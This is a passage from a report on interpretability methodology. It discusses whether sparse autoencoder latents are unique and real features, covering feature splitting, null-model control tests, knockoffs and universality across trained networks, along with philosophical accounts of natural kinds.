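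The unstable latents had some structure. Their directions occupied a smaller part of the space than those of the stable latents, and the part found in one run closely approximated the part found in another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region and divide it differently, as two people might choose different axes for the same disc. But this region spans around 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

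To check whether this mechanism could cause instability, the researchers built artificial activations from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted and the other twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The low spark explains this, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The researchers had made the data from all 100 directions, so the twenty that the SAEs failed to find were as real as the eighty they recovered.

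Training can also miss a dictionary that is identifiable. Wang and colleagues generated activations by combining 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, five at a time, so the spark condition almost certainly holds. An ordinary SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. An ordered SAE, trained by switching on only the first few latents, reached 0.81. On Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, the ordered SAE's first thousand or so latents were more stable than those of its closest rivals, but its latents were less stable on average.

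Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the field to prioritize this kind of consistency. They also proved, according to Wang and colleagues, that an SAE that always keeps k latents and reconstructs perfectly has a spark greater than 2k, so its features are unique. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly. An ordinary SAE's encoder also computes only a single weighted sum per latent, which may be too simple to find the best description even when one exists.

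Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability as agreement between independent training runs, because a learned dictionary can't be compared with the true one. They require runs to agree on both the directions and which latents are active, and they prove that agreement on directions doesn't guarantee agreement on active latents. Their redesigned SAE lets latents take negative values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. The usual condition for identifiability covers all combinations of latents and is impractical to check, so they replace it with one that covers only the combinations that occur. The new SAE had lower error and was more stable than the standard version that keeps the k largest values.

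Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features, because if two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But it isn't sufficient, because two runs with the same flaw can agree and both be wrong.

### Splitting, absorption and stitching

The latents in a dictionary also depend on its size. A single latent that responds to mathematics in general in a small dictionary may be replaced in a larger one by separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* studies this along with a related problem, in which a general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, like the detector for words starting with S that did not activate on "short".

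The sparsity penalty can cause this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for the word "short", with amounts u and v. The activation for "short" is up + vq, which uses two latents. But it can also be written as

up + vq = (u − v)p + v(p + q).

If u and v are always equal, the first term vanishes. A single latent along p + q then describes "short" completely, and the latent for S is off. If v is sometimes larger than u, this rewriting needs a negative amount of p, which SAEs don't allow, so the data can rule it out.

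Peng and colleagues use a similar identity, which adds to the amount of p and subtracts some of p from the direction q. It never produces negative amounts, so no quantity of data can rule it out. So the direction for "short" is not unique if every such word also starts with S. But each latent is active on exactly the same tokens whichever direction one chooses.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE blends correlated features together if its dictionary is too small, with fewer latents than there are true features. They think both conditions, correlated features and too few latents, almost certainly hold for the SAEs that researchers train on language models.

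Leask and colleagues made the most direct test of whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them by a method they call stitching, in which they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent duplicated information already there and could only be added by replacing old latents.

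Some latents in the larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smaller ones. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the dictionary of 768, and the smaller dictionary's error was noticeably higher on text containing the phrase. Other latents in the larger dictionaries looked like combinations of several latents from the smaller ones.

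To look for such combinations systematically, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on activations.

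This is strong evidence against treating any one of these dictionaries as canonical, but weaker evidence that Einstein is not a feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and a circuit could read the Einstein direction even if that direction is mostly a sum of others. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

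### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues think much of this instability comes from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They call the true features atoms. They argue that if atoms exist, a dictionary too small to hold all of them will still recover the most common ones, as long as it allows the right number of active latents. A larger dictionary will recover the same atoms plus some rarer ones. They call this the recovery principle.

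Roughly, the theorem behind it is that a dictionary of size m recovers an atom if the atom occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the atoms ranked below the m-th combined. It assumes that no two atoms always occur together, though a separate version covers general features that accompany specific ones.

In one illustration, a person with a very limited vocabulary sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, she would also need a word for "no sidewalk", which makes two words, the same number as if she had "tree" and "sidewalk".

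The principle leads to three predictions, which they tested on embedding models from Google and Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. They used 90 million texts and SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

The first prediction is that latents persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. The second is that SAEs trained on different texts overlap. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of training sets. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, so similarity between the datasets doesn't by itself explain the overlap.

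The third prediction is that general latents lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. If a small dictionary has only one latent for pets, that latent will be a blend that responds to every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", and neither responds to all pets. With three, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules. In Google's model, the latent for words starting with "a" behaved much like this. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which that latent was active.

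| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

But the dip in the middle went away when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one. Splitting may therefore have more to do with sparsity than with size. This might also reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries grew more than a hundredfold while the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues would expect molecules under those conditions, and the Einstein latent could be one. Training the same dictionaries with many more active latents and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would test this.

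The results go well beyond what the theory guarantees. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to √m. For a dictionary of 4,096, √m is 64, and the constant of proportionality is unknown. About 2,900 directions persisted. Peng and colleagues say their bound is loose, and in simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. Still, the gap means that the persistence could have some other cause. They also have no independent list of the atoms, and in the analysis of molecules they use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins. A dictionary ten times larger might split those latents too.

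The biggest gap is that Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings. An embedding is a network's final output, trained to capture what a whole text is about. A language model's residual stream may also hold intermediate results, such as a count or a half-finished inference, that don't correspond to any topic. They call the residual stream the natural next test. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude little from their results about the layers where most researchers look for features, and nothing about whether later layers use the persistent directions.

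### When non-uniqueness counts against realism

The instrumentalist's argument from underdetermination starts from the premise that many decompositions fit the same activations about equally well. There is now fairly good evidence for this, at least for SAEs of the usual sizes. How much it weakens the case for realism depends on how the dictionaries differ.

Sometimes two dictionaries don't really disagree, because they describe the same region of activation space with different units, as two pairs of axes can describe the same disc. This may be true of many of GPT-2's unstable latents. The realist then has to give up the claim that the region has one correct set of units, but she can still say that the region exists, because every run finds it. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved something similar for data that depend nonlinearly on hidden variables.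 The data may not separate the individual variables, but they can separate the group that influences two observations from the groups that influence only one.

In other cases the dictionaries describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers regard feature splitting as a problem only because they assume there is a single true decomposition. If there isn't one, a latent for mathematics and a latent for algebra can both be right, just as "mammal" and "dog" are both right about the same animal. This is a good reply to the view that splitting shows features are unreal. But it doesn't help with the activation (9, 12, 16), which has two descriptions at the same level of detail, one that includes French and one that doesn't. If these are claims about how much French the next layer receives, at most one of them is correct.

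The six and nine latents for coloured shapes are rivals of this more serious kind. While the strengths stay equal, no activation in the data can distinguish them. But they differ on r + 2c, an activation that never occurs naturally. A researcher can create that activation and see how the next layer responds. If some part of the layer responds to the extra circle and ignores the colour, she has a reason to prefer the six. In this case underdetermination means only that the evidence so far was too narrow, and it refutes neither realism nor uniqueness.

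If two dictionaries remained tied after researchers had considered the weights, every possible input and every intervention, that would refute realism about the units, because no fact would be left to make one of them the network's own. No published comparison has shown this for the dictionaries of a language model, because most of them look only at activations and directions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. If they don't, that may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it must matter to someone who wants to know how the network works, since two incompatible accounts can't both be correct.

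Uniqueness would not prove realism either. Principal components are unique for almost any data, and hardly anyone thinks a language model computes with them. In the network that draws animals, a latent for giraffes might well appear with every seed and at every dictionary size above some minimum because giraffes are common in the requests. All the runs share the same texts and loss function, and either could explain why they agree.

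## Control experiments: can the method produce features that are not there?

Researchers can check whether a result, such as agreement between SAEs, comes from the network by running the method on a case where the network could not be the source of that result.

An artifact is a result that a method would give even without the structure it reports. For example, in 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures many thousands of points, and if each is tested separately, a few will seem to respond by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the response disappeared.

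The salmon served as a null model, a case built to lack the structure in question but otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. A result is evidence of the structure only to the extent that the null model gives a different result. The right null model depends on the claim. To test whether a probe has memorised its labels, researchers can train it on meaningless ones. An untrained network tests the claim that latents reflect what a network learned, and an SAE with random directions tests the claim that SAE training found good ones. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, randomising the SAE and randomising the network under study test different explanations of why latents look interpretable.

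### Probes and control tasks

The null model for probes is a set of random labels, like the random tags in Voita and Titov's experiments. John Hewitt and Percy Liang standardized it in 2019 as the control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. By this measure, a probe that scores 93% on the real task and 60% on the control task is better evidence than one that scores 95% and 90%. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but much less selective.

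Even a selective probe may be reading leftover information that the network never uses. Suppose a probe with weights v reads French from an activation x. If the next layer multiplies x by any invertible matrix W, a probe with weights vW⁻¹ gets the same reading, because vW⁻¹Wx = vx. W could be random, so a layer that has learned nothing can still preserve the information about French. Transformers preserve information by default, since each layer adds to the residual stream and whatever was there stays until some layer cancels it. Selectivity therefore doesn't show that the layer put the information there.

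### The Othello board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello network mentioned earlier without showing it a board. Linear probes for black and white did badly, so they tried probes with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions. At the best layer, these got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong, so the probe was not simply working out the board from the list of moves. The trained network represented the board, but apparently not as directions, which made the case look like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

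The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours". Let s be +1 if a piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The piece is black exactly when s × t = 1. A linear probe computes a·s + b·t + c, which must be positive for both black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two results gives 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases likewise require c to be negative, so no linear probe can tell black from white using s and t. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply s by t, so the nonlinear probe had been computing part of its answer itself.

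It isn't obvious that "mine" is the network's own variable. "Black" and "mine" are related in the same way as "rainy" and "Minnesotan" in Miller's example. A piece is black if it is mine and it is Black's turn, or if neither is true. Equally, a piece is mine if it is black and it is Black's turn, or if neither is true. An instrumentalist could say that Nanda merely found the terms that suit linear probes.

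A realist can reply that the network treats the two sets of labels differently. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out "mine" but not "black". Tracking "mine" and "yours" also lets the network use one rule for both players, because a move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. These are good reasons to think that Nanda's labels are closer to what the network computes with. But this argument covers only two sets of labels that people happened to think of, and a third, untried set could pass the random-weights control just as easily.

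### Dictionaries for untrained networks

SAEs need no labels, so Hewitt and Liang's kind of control task doesn't apply to them. Instead, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models, with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the mean and spread of the original weight matrix. In another they randomised everything except the vectors the model looks up for each token, and a third was the model before training. As a harsher control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the input carried no consistent information about the text.

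They used a language model to label 100 latents from each SAE and to score the labels, much as in the procedure described earlier. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control with random inputs was close to chance. In smaller models, the trained version's scores were more clearly above the randomised version's. A high average label score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

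Heap and colleagues suggest that an untrained network may simply preserve structure in its input. Suppose the activations are sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z gives the amount of each. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can find the sparse structure as easily as before. A random network may also add sparse structure. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a small random MLP were easy to describe sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian, with no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues left open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

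Earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that, unlike in language, useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data. If they aren't rare, the data contain less sparsity for a random network to pass on to its activations.

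Some interpretability researchers accepted the new result but thought the labelling procedure partly explained it, according to a reply in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* A latent that responds to a single token is very easy to label, and a random network can produce many such latents.

Trained and randomised networks do differ in what their latents respond to. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents track things that many different words can express. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

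Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although labels for the random network's latents could still score highly. The drop is slightly puzzling if a random network just passes on its tokens, because the same tokens should then turn up in every run. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents, so the latents in different runs may have represented different groups of tokens.

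### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained its thresholds and the dictionary's directions. In a third, called soft-frozen, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

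They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. For probing, they picked the single latent that best predicted a labelled property, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they copied latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while its other facts about Paris stayed the same. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

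| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE's latents scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE's. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests, across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Their conclusion that the baselines match real SAEs therefore overstates the results, although the baselines do come uncomfortably close.

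The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, any learned direction f is almost perpendicular to a random starting direction r. A latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which is still within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to f, far more than chance would produce. The latent can therefore carry a good deal of what training found. The stricter versions are more informative, because with the limit at 0.95 the similarity to f can't exceed about 0.31, but probing still reached 0.64 and editing 0.68.

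Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing scores to the number of latents. With tens of thousands to choose from, some are bound to correlate with any property, as some points in the salmon's brain were bound to correlate with the photographs. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. That seems right, though many claims that latents are real rest on these tests.

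### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also build the activations themselves, so they know which features are there. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each activation, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all the planted features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the k largest values in each activation, recovered 99.9%.

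When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

The test may be unrealistically hard in one respect. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304, so the planted features interfere with each other much more. But Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks are harder, because their features are correlated and the planted ones are not. Other tests with planted features have had very different results. Heap and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs recovered their planted features almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was in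 the right range and there were enough latents. In an experiment with 128 planted features that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, recovery by the k-largest design fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

Success thus depends heavily on settings that nobody knows how to choose for a real network. These tests are valuable because they can show that a method fails even when its assumptions hold, but they can't show that a language model's activations are built from sparse directions. A recovered direction may also have no effect on what a network does. *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026) reported this for most of the directions recovered in a toy model.

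Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, looked for something like a known answer inside a real network. GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible. Makelov and colleagues described each such sentence by three attributes: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the name to be predicted is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute.

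Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary to edit activations, for example subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's to make the model treat Mary as Anna. In over 80% of cases, such edits led to the same prediction as replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence that had the new value. SAEs trained on these sentences found interpretable latents but gave less control, even with up to six latents changed per edit. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more. SAEs with random, fixed directions did much worse than normal ones trained on the same sentences, but about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. A demanding enough test can therefore distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one, but the general-purpose dictionary, the kind an auditor would probably have, did not pass this test.

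Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a feature that is there. One attention head used both names, and removing either changed the model's output by about the same amount. But the SAEs consistently learned latents for the name to be predicted and hardly any for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the name to be predicted, latents for the repeated name began to appear. The lack of a latent for some property is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

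The supervised dictionary is an imperfect standard because Makelov and colleagues chose the three attributes themselves. It shows that one good decomposition exists for this task, but an SAE could in principle find a different one that is just as good. Their main editing test therefore let the SAE use any of its latents, whatever they seemed to represent.

### Knockoffs

Suppose a researcher tests all 32,768 latents of a dictionary for a connection with sentiment, and each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About 1,600 latents will pass even if none has any connection. She therefore wants to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the latents she selects. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, artificial copies that give each latent its own null model.

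1. Record the latents' activity on labelled texts. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 most active latents of an SAE for a small Pythia model.
2. Make a knockoff for each latent, which is a list of random numbers with the same average and spread and the same correlations with the other latents. The labels play no part in this, so a knockoff can't say anything about sentiment that the real latents don't already say.
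3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and artificial.
4. For each latent, calculate W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) divided by (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the latents with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a useless latent helps the classifier no more than its knockoff does, so its W is as likely to be 0.2 as −0.2. The number of very negative values therefore estimates how many useless latents have very positive ones. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. For the ratio to stay below 0.1, at most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or lower. The method guarantees that on average no more than a tenth of the selected latents, here about 13, are false discoveries.

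This guarantee depends on the knockoffs resembling the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but a typical latent is zero on most inputs and occasionally large, so the guarantee is only approximate here. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on, so it is hard to tell how accurate it would be on new ones.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow. A latent for French should fail a test for sentiment, however real it is, and two good sentiment latents that are active together may split the weight between them and both fail. Enkhbayar also suspects that the latents with the most negative W encode misleading patterns, but the method treats such values as due to chance. The 129 selected latents share a statistical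 association with a label, which a good probe also has.

### Latents that miss similar texts

These checks all look for latents that respond when they shouldn't, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for latents that stay silent when they should respond. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that also activate it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. They didn't give the language model a label for the latent, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

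They tested a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored 0.9 or higher, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were similar to the originals, they had people compare some of them without knowing where they came from. The raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. These figures exclude nearly 80% of the latents in the million-latent dictionary, which were too rare or depended too much on long context to test.

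About 6% of the well-labelled latents is a small share, but it matters which ones they are. If a latent labelled as detecting harmful requests stays off for half of them, it could falsely reassure an auditor. A realist could say that the latent responds to something narrower, which the network distinguishes but neither the human judges nor the language model noticed. The latent could then still count as a real feature, but the auditor would have misunderstood what it detects.

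### What passing a null test shows

If a latent disappears when the network's weights are random, training produced the structure behind it, or at least made it much easier to find. SAEs therefore capture more than the statistics of their input. But the giraffe latent in the imagined drawing network would presumably pass this test too, even though the drawing layers don't use it, because an untrained network wouldn't group giraffes together. Passing doesn't show that a dictionary is unique, because a trained network can have two equally good dictionaries that an untrained one lacks. Comparison with a random network can also miss wrong labels. If positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, a latent for exclamation marks could pass the knockoff test for sentiment, and the researcher would discover the mistake only by testing the latent on enthusiastic reviews that have none.

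## Shared features across models and the idea of natural kinds

A latent that passes every control test in one network might not appear in any other, so researchers also look for features that recur in separately trained networks. They call this recurrence universality, and many regard it as the best evidence that features are more than a convenient description.

### Strong and weak universality

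Strong universality is the claim that all capable models converge on the same units, whatever their design, task or training data. Weak universality is the narrower claim that models with similar tasks, data and architectures learn similar units. The weak claim could be true simply because similar causes have similar effects. The strong claim would need an explanation that covers very different models, and the obvious one is that they all learn about the same world.

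A feature can be real without being universal. If one model memorised a phone number and its later layers read the number along some direction, that direction would be a feature of that model even if no other model had it. But if many models share a feature, that needs an explanation, and the realist's argument starts from there.

1. Separately trained networks share many features.
2. Neither chance nor similar training methods can explain this.
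3. The best explanation is that the features reflect structure in the world.
4. Groupings that reflect structure in the world, and so support reliable predictions, are natural kinds.
5. So shared features track natural kinds.

### What makes a kind natural

In 1843 John Stuart Mill contrasted real kinds with groupings such as "white things". White things share only their whiteness, so a discovery about chalk gives no reason to expect the same of snow. Samples of a real kind such as gold share a density, a melting point and many other properties that nobody had measured in Mill's day, so a test on one sample is a good guide to the rest.

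W. V. Quine asked in 1969 why our sense of similarity should match the world's groupings. He credited natural selection, because animals that made bad predictions tended to die before they could breed. Training plausibly shapes networks in a similar way, since it changes the weights when predictions are poor. But Quine also pointed out that colour, which is very important to our sense of similarity, hardly matters in physics. So learners can share a useful grouping that doesn't reflect anything fundamental.

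Later philosophers loosened the idea to fit biology. Richard Boyd held that a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. No single property is essential to being a tiger, since there are white tigers and three-legged ones, but common descent and interbreeding keep the usual properties together. Muhammad Ali Khalidi holds that kinds are nodes in causal networks, where some properties reliably cause others. He allows kinds in psychology and medicine, and kinds that cut across each other.

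John Dupré goes further and argues that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify living things. Botanists long put onions in the lily family, while cooks group them differently, and neither classification is mistaken. If Dupré is right, two networks with different features could both be classifying the world correctly. Agreement between networks might then show that they have similar purposes.

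A feature may represent a natural kind, as a unit for gold would, or features may themselves form natural kinds. For example, curve detectors in many image classifiers could be so alike that a discovery about one holds for the others. On Boyd's account, they would form a kind only if some mechanism, such as training on photographs, kept producing their shared properties together. Features that form kinds would be enough for researchers who hope to apply lessons from small models to large ones, and weak universality might provide such features.

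### How much agreement is worth

Premise 2 is the hardest to establish, because agreement between networks is evidence only to the extent that the networks are independent. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of learning a latent for some property if the property reflects real structure, and a 20% chance of learning it by accident if it doesn't. If five models learn independently, the latent is (0.8/0.2)⁵ = 1,024 times as likely to appear in all five if the structure is real as if it isn't.

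Now suppose that the models learned from much the same text. Suppose also that if the structure isn't real, there is still a 10% chance that a quirk of this text gives every model an 80% chance of learning the property. The probability that all five learn it without real structure is then 0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.033. With real structure it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, so the agreement is now only about ten times as likely if the structure is real. Adding more models hardly changes this ratio, which stays below ten however many there are, because the same quirk would affect them all.

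The physicist Jean Perrin had much better evidence for atoms. By 1913 he had collected about a dozen ways to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. The methods drew on the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and other phenomena, and the results all fell between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. An error in the theory of radioactivity would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number as an error in the theory of viscosity, so the agreement made it hard to believe that atoms were only a useful fiction.

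Networks that differ only in their random seed are much less independent than Perrin's methods. They share their text, architecture and optimiser, so their agreement shows little more than that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. SAE dictionaries trained on different texts can also overlap, but the network's own training data stays the same. Comparing a language model with an image classifier comes closer to Perrin's situation.

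### Neurons, latents and circuits

In an early test of whether networks learn the same features, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier four times from different starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it best. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5: 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

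Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them, which supports independence but counts against uniqueness. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, so these experiments support shared subspaces mainly in the early layers.

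In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, recording neuron activations on 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to words that start with a particular letter. A realist can say that neurons are the wrong units to compare because of superposition, and that latents should match better.

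There is some evidence that different models learn similar features. Bricken and colleagues found that latents from two one-layer models with different seeds resembled each other more than the models' neurons did. Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) matched latents between language models of different sizes by correlating their activity. They then checked whether latents whose directions are close together in one model are also close together in the other, and found much more similarity than random pairing would give, especially in the middle layers. The comparison with random pairs is important because every latent has a best match in the other model, however poor. But it isn't a complete control, because even random networks can produce latents for single tokens, so matches between more abstract latents are better evidence.

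Nobody has a list of the right features to check a language model's features against. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) therefore chose a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, combining the elements of a group. The hours on a clock form a group, in which 7 + 8 = 3. So do the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle.

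According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks solve the task by turning each element into a matrix. On a 12-hour clock, the matrix for hour a is a rotation by 30ka degrees, where k is a whole number that can differ from network to network. Multiplying two such matrices adds the angles. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

2 cos(30° × k × (a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is correct. For 7 + 8, a network with k = 1 gives the wrong answer 4 a score of 1.73, and a network with k = 5 gives it −1.73. Both give the right answer, 3, a score of 2. They have the same method and the same outputs, but the quantities they calculate along the way are different.

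Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and reported this method in all of them, but the choice of matrices varied. In 50 runs on the shuffles, most networks used two of the available types of matrix, some used more, and one type never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality holds and strong universality doesn't. They use "strong universality" to mean that models trained in similar ways learn the same features, which is roughly what this report calls weak universality. Their result therefore supports agreement on the overall method but counts against even the modest claim about individual features. They suggested that there might still be a "periodic table" of features from which each network draws a selection.

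Dashiell Stander and colleagues also dispute the method. They studied networks trained on shuffles and concluded that the networks sort the shuffles into sets based on the group's subgroups rather than multiplying matrices. Evidence that many networks share a mechanism depends on having understood each network correctly, so disagreement between two teams about such small networks is a reason to treat that evidence with caution.

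### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues also relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

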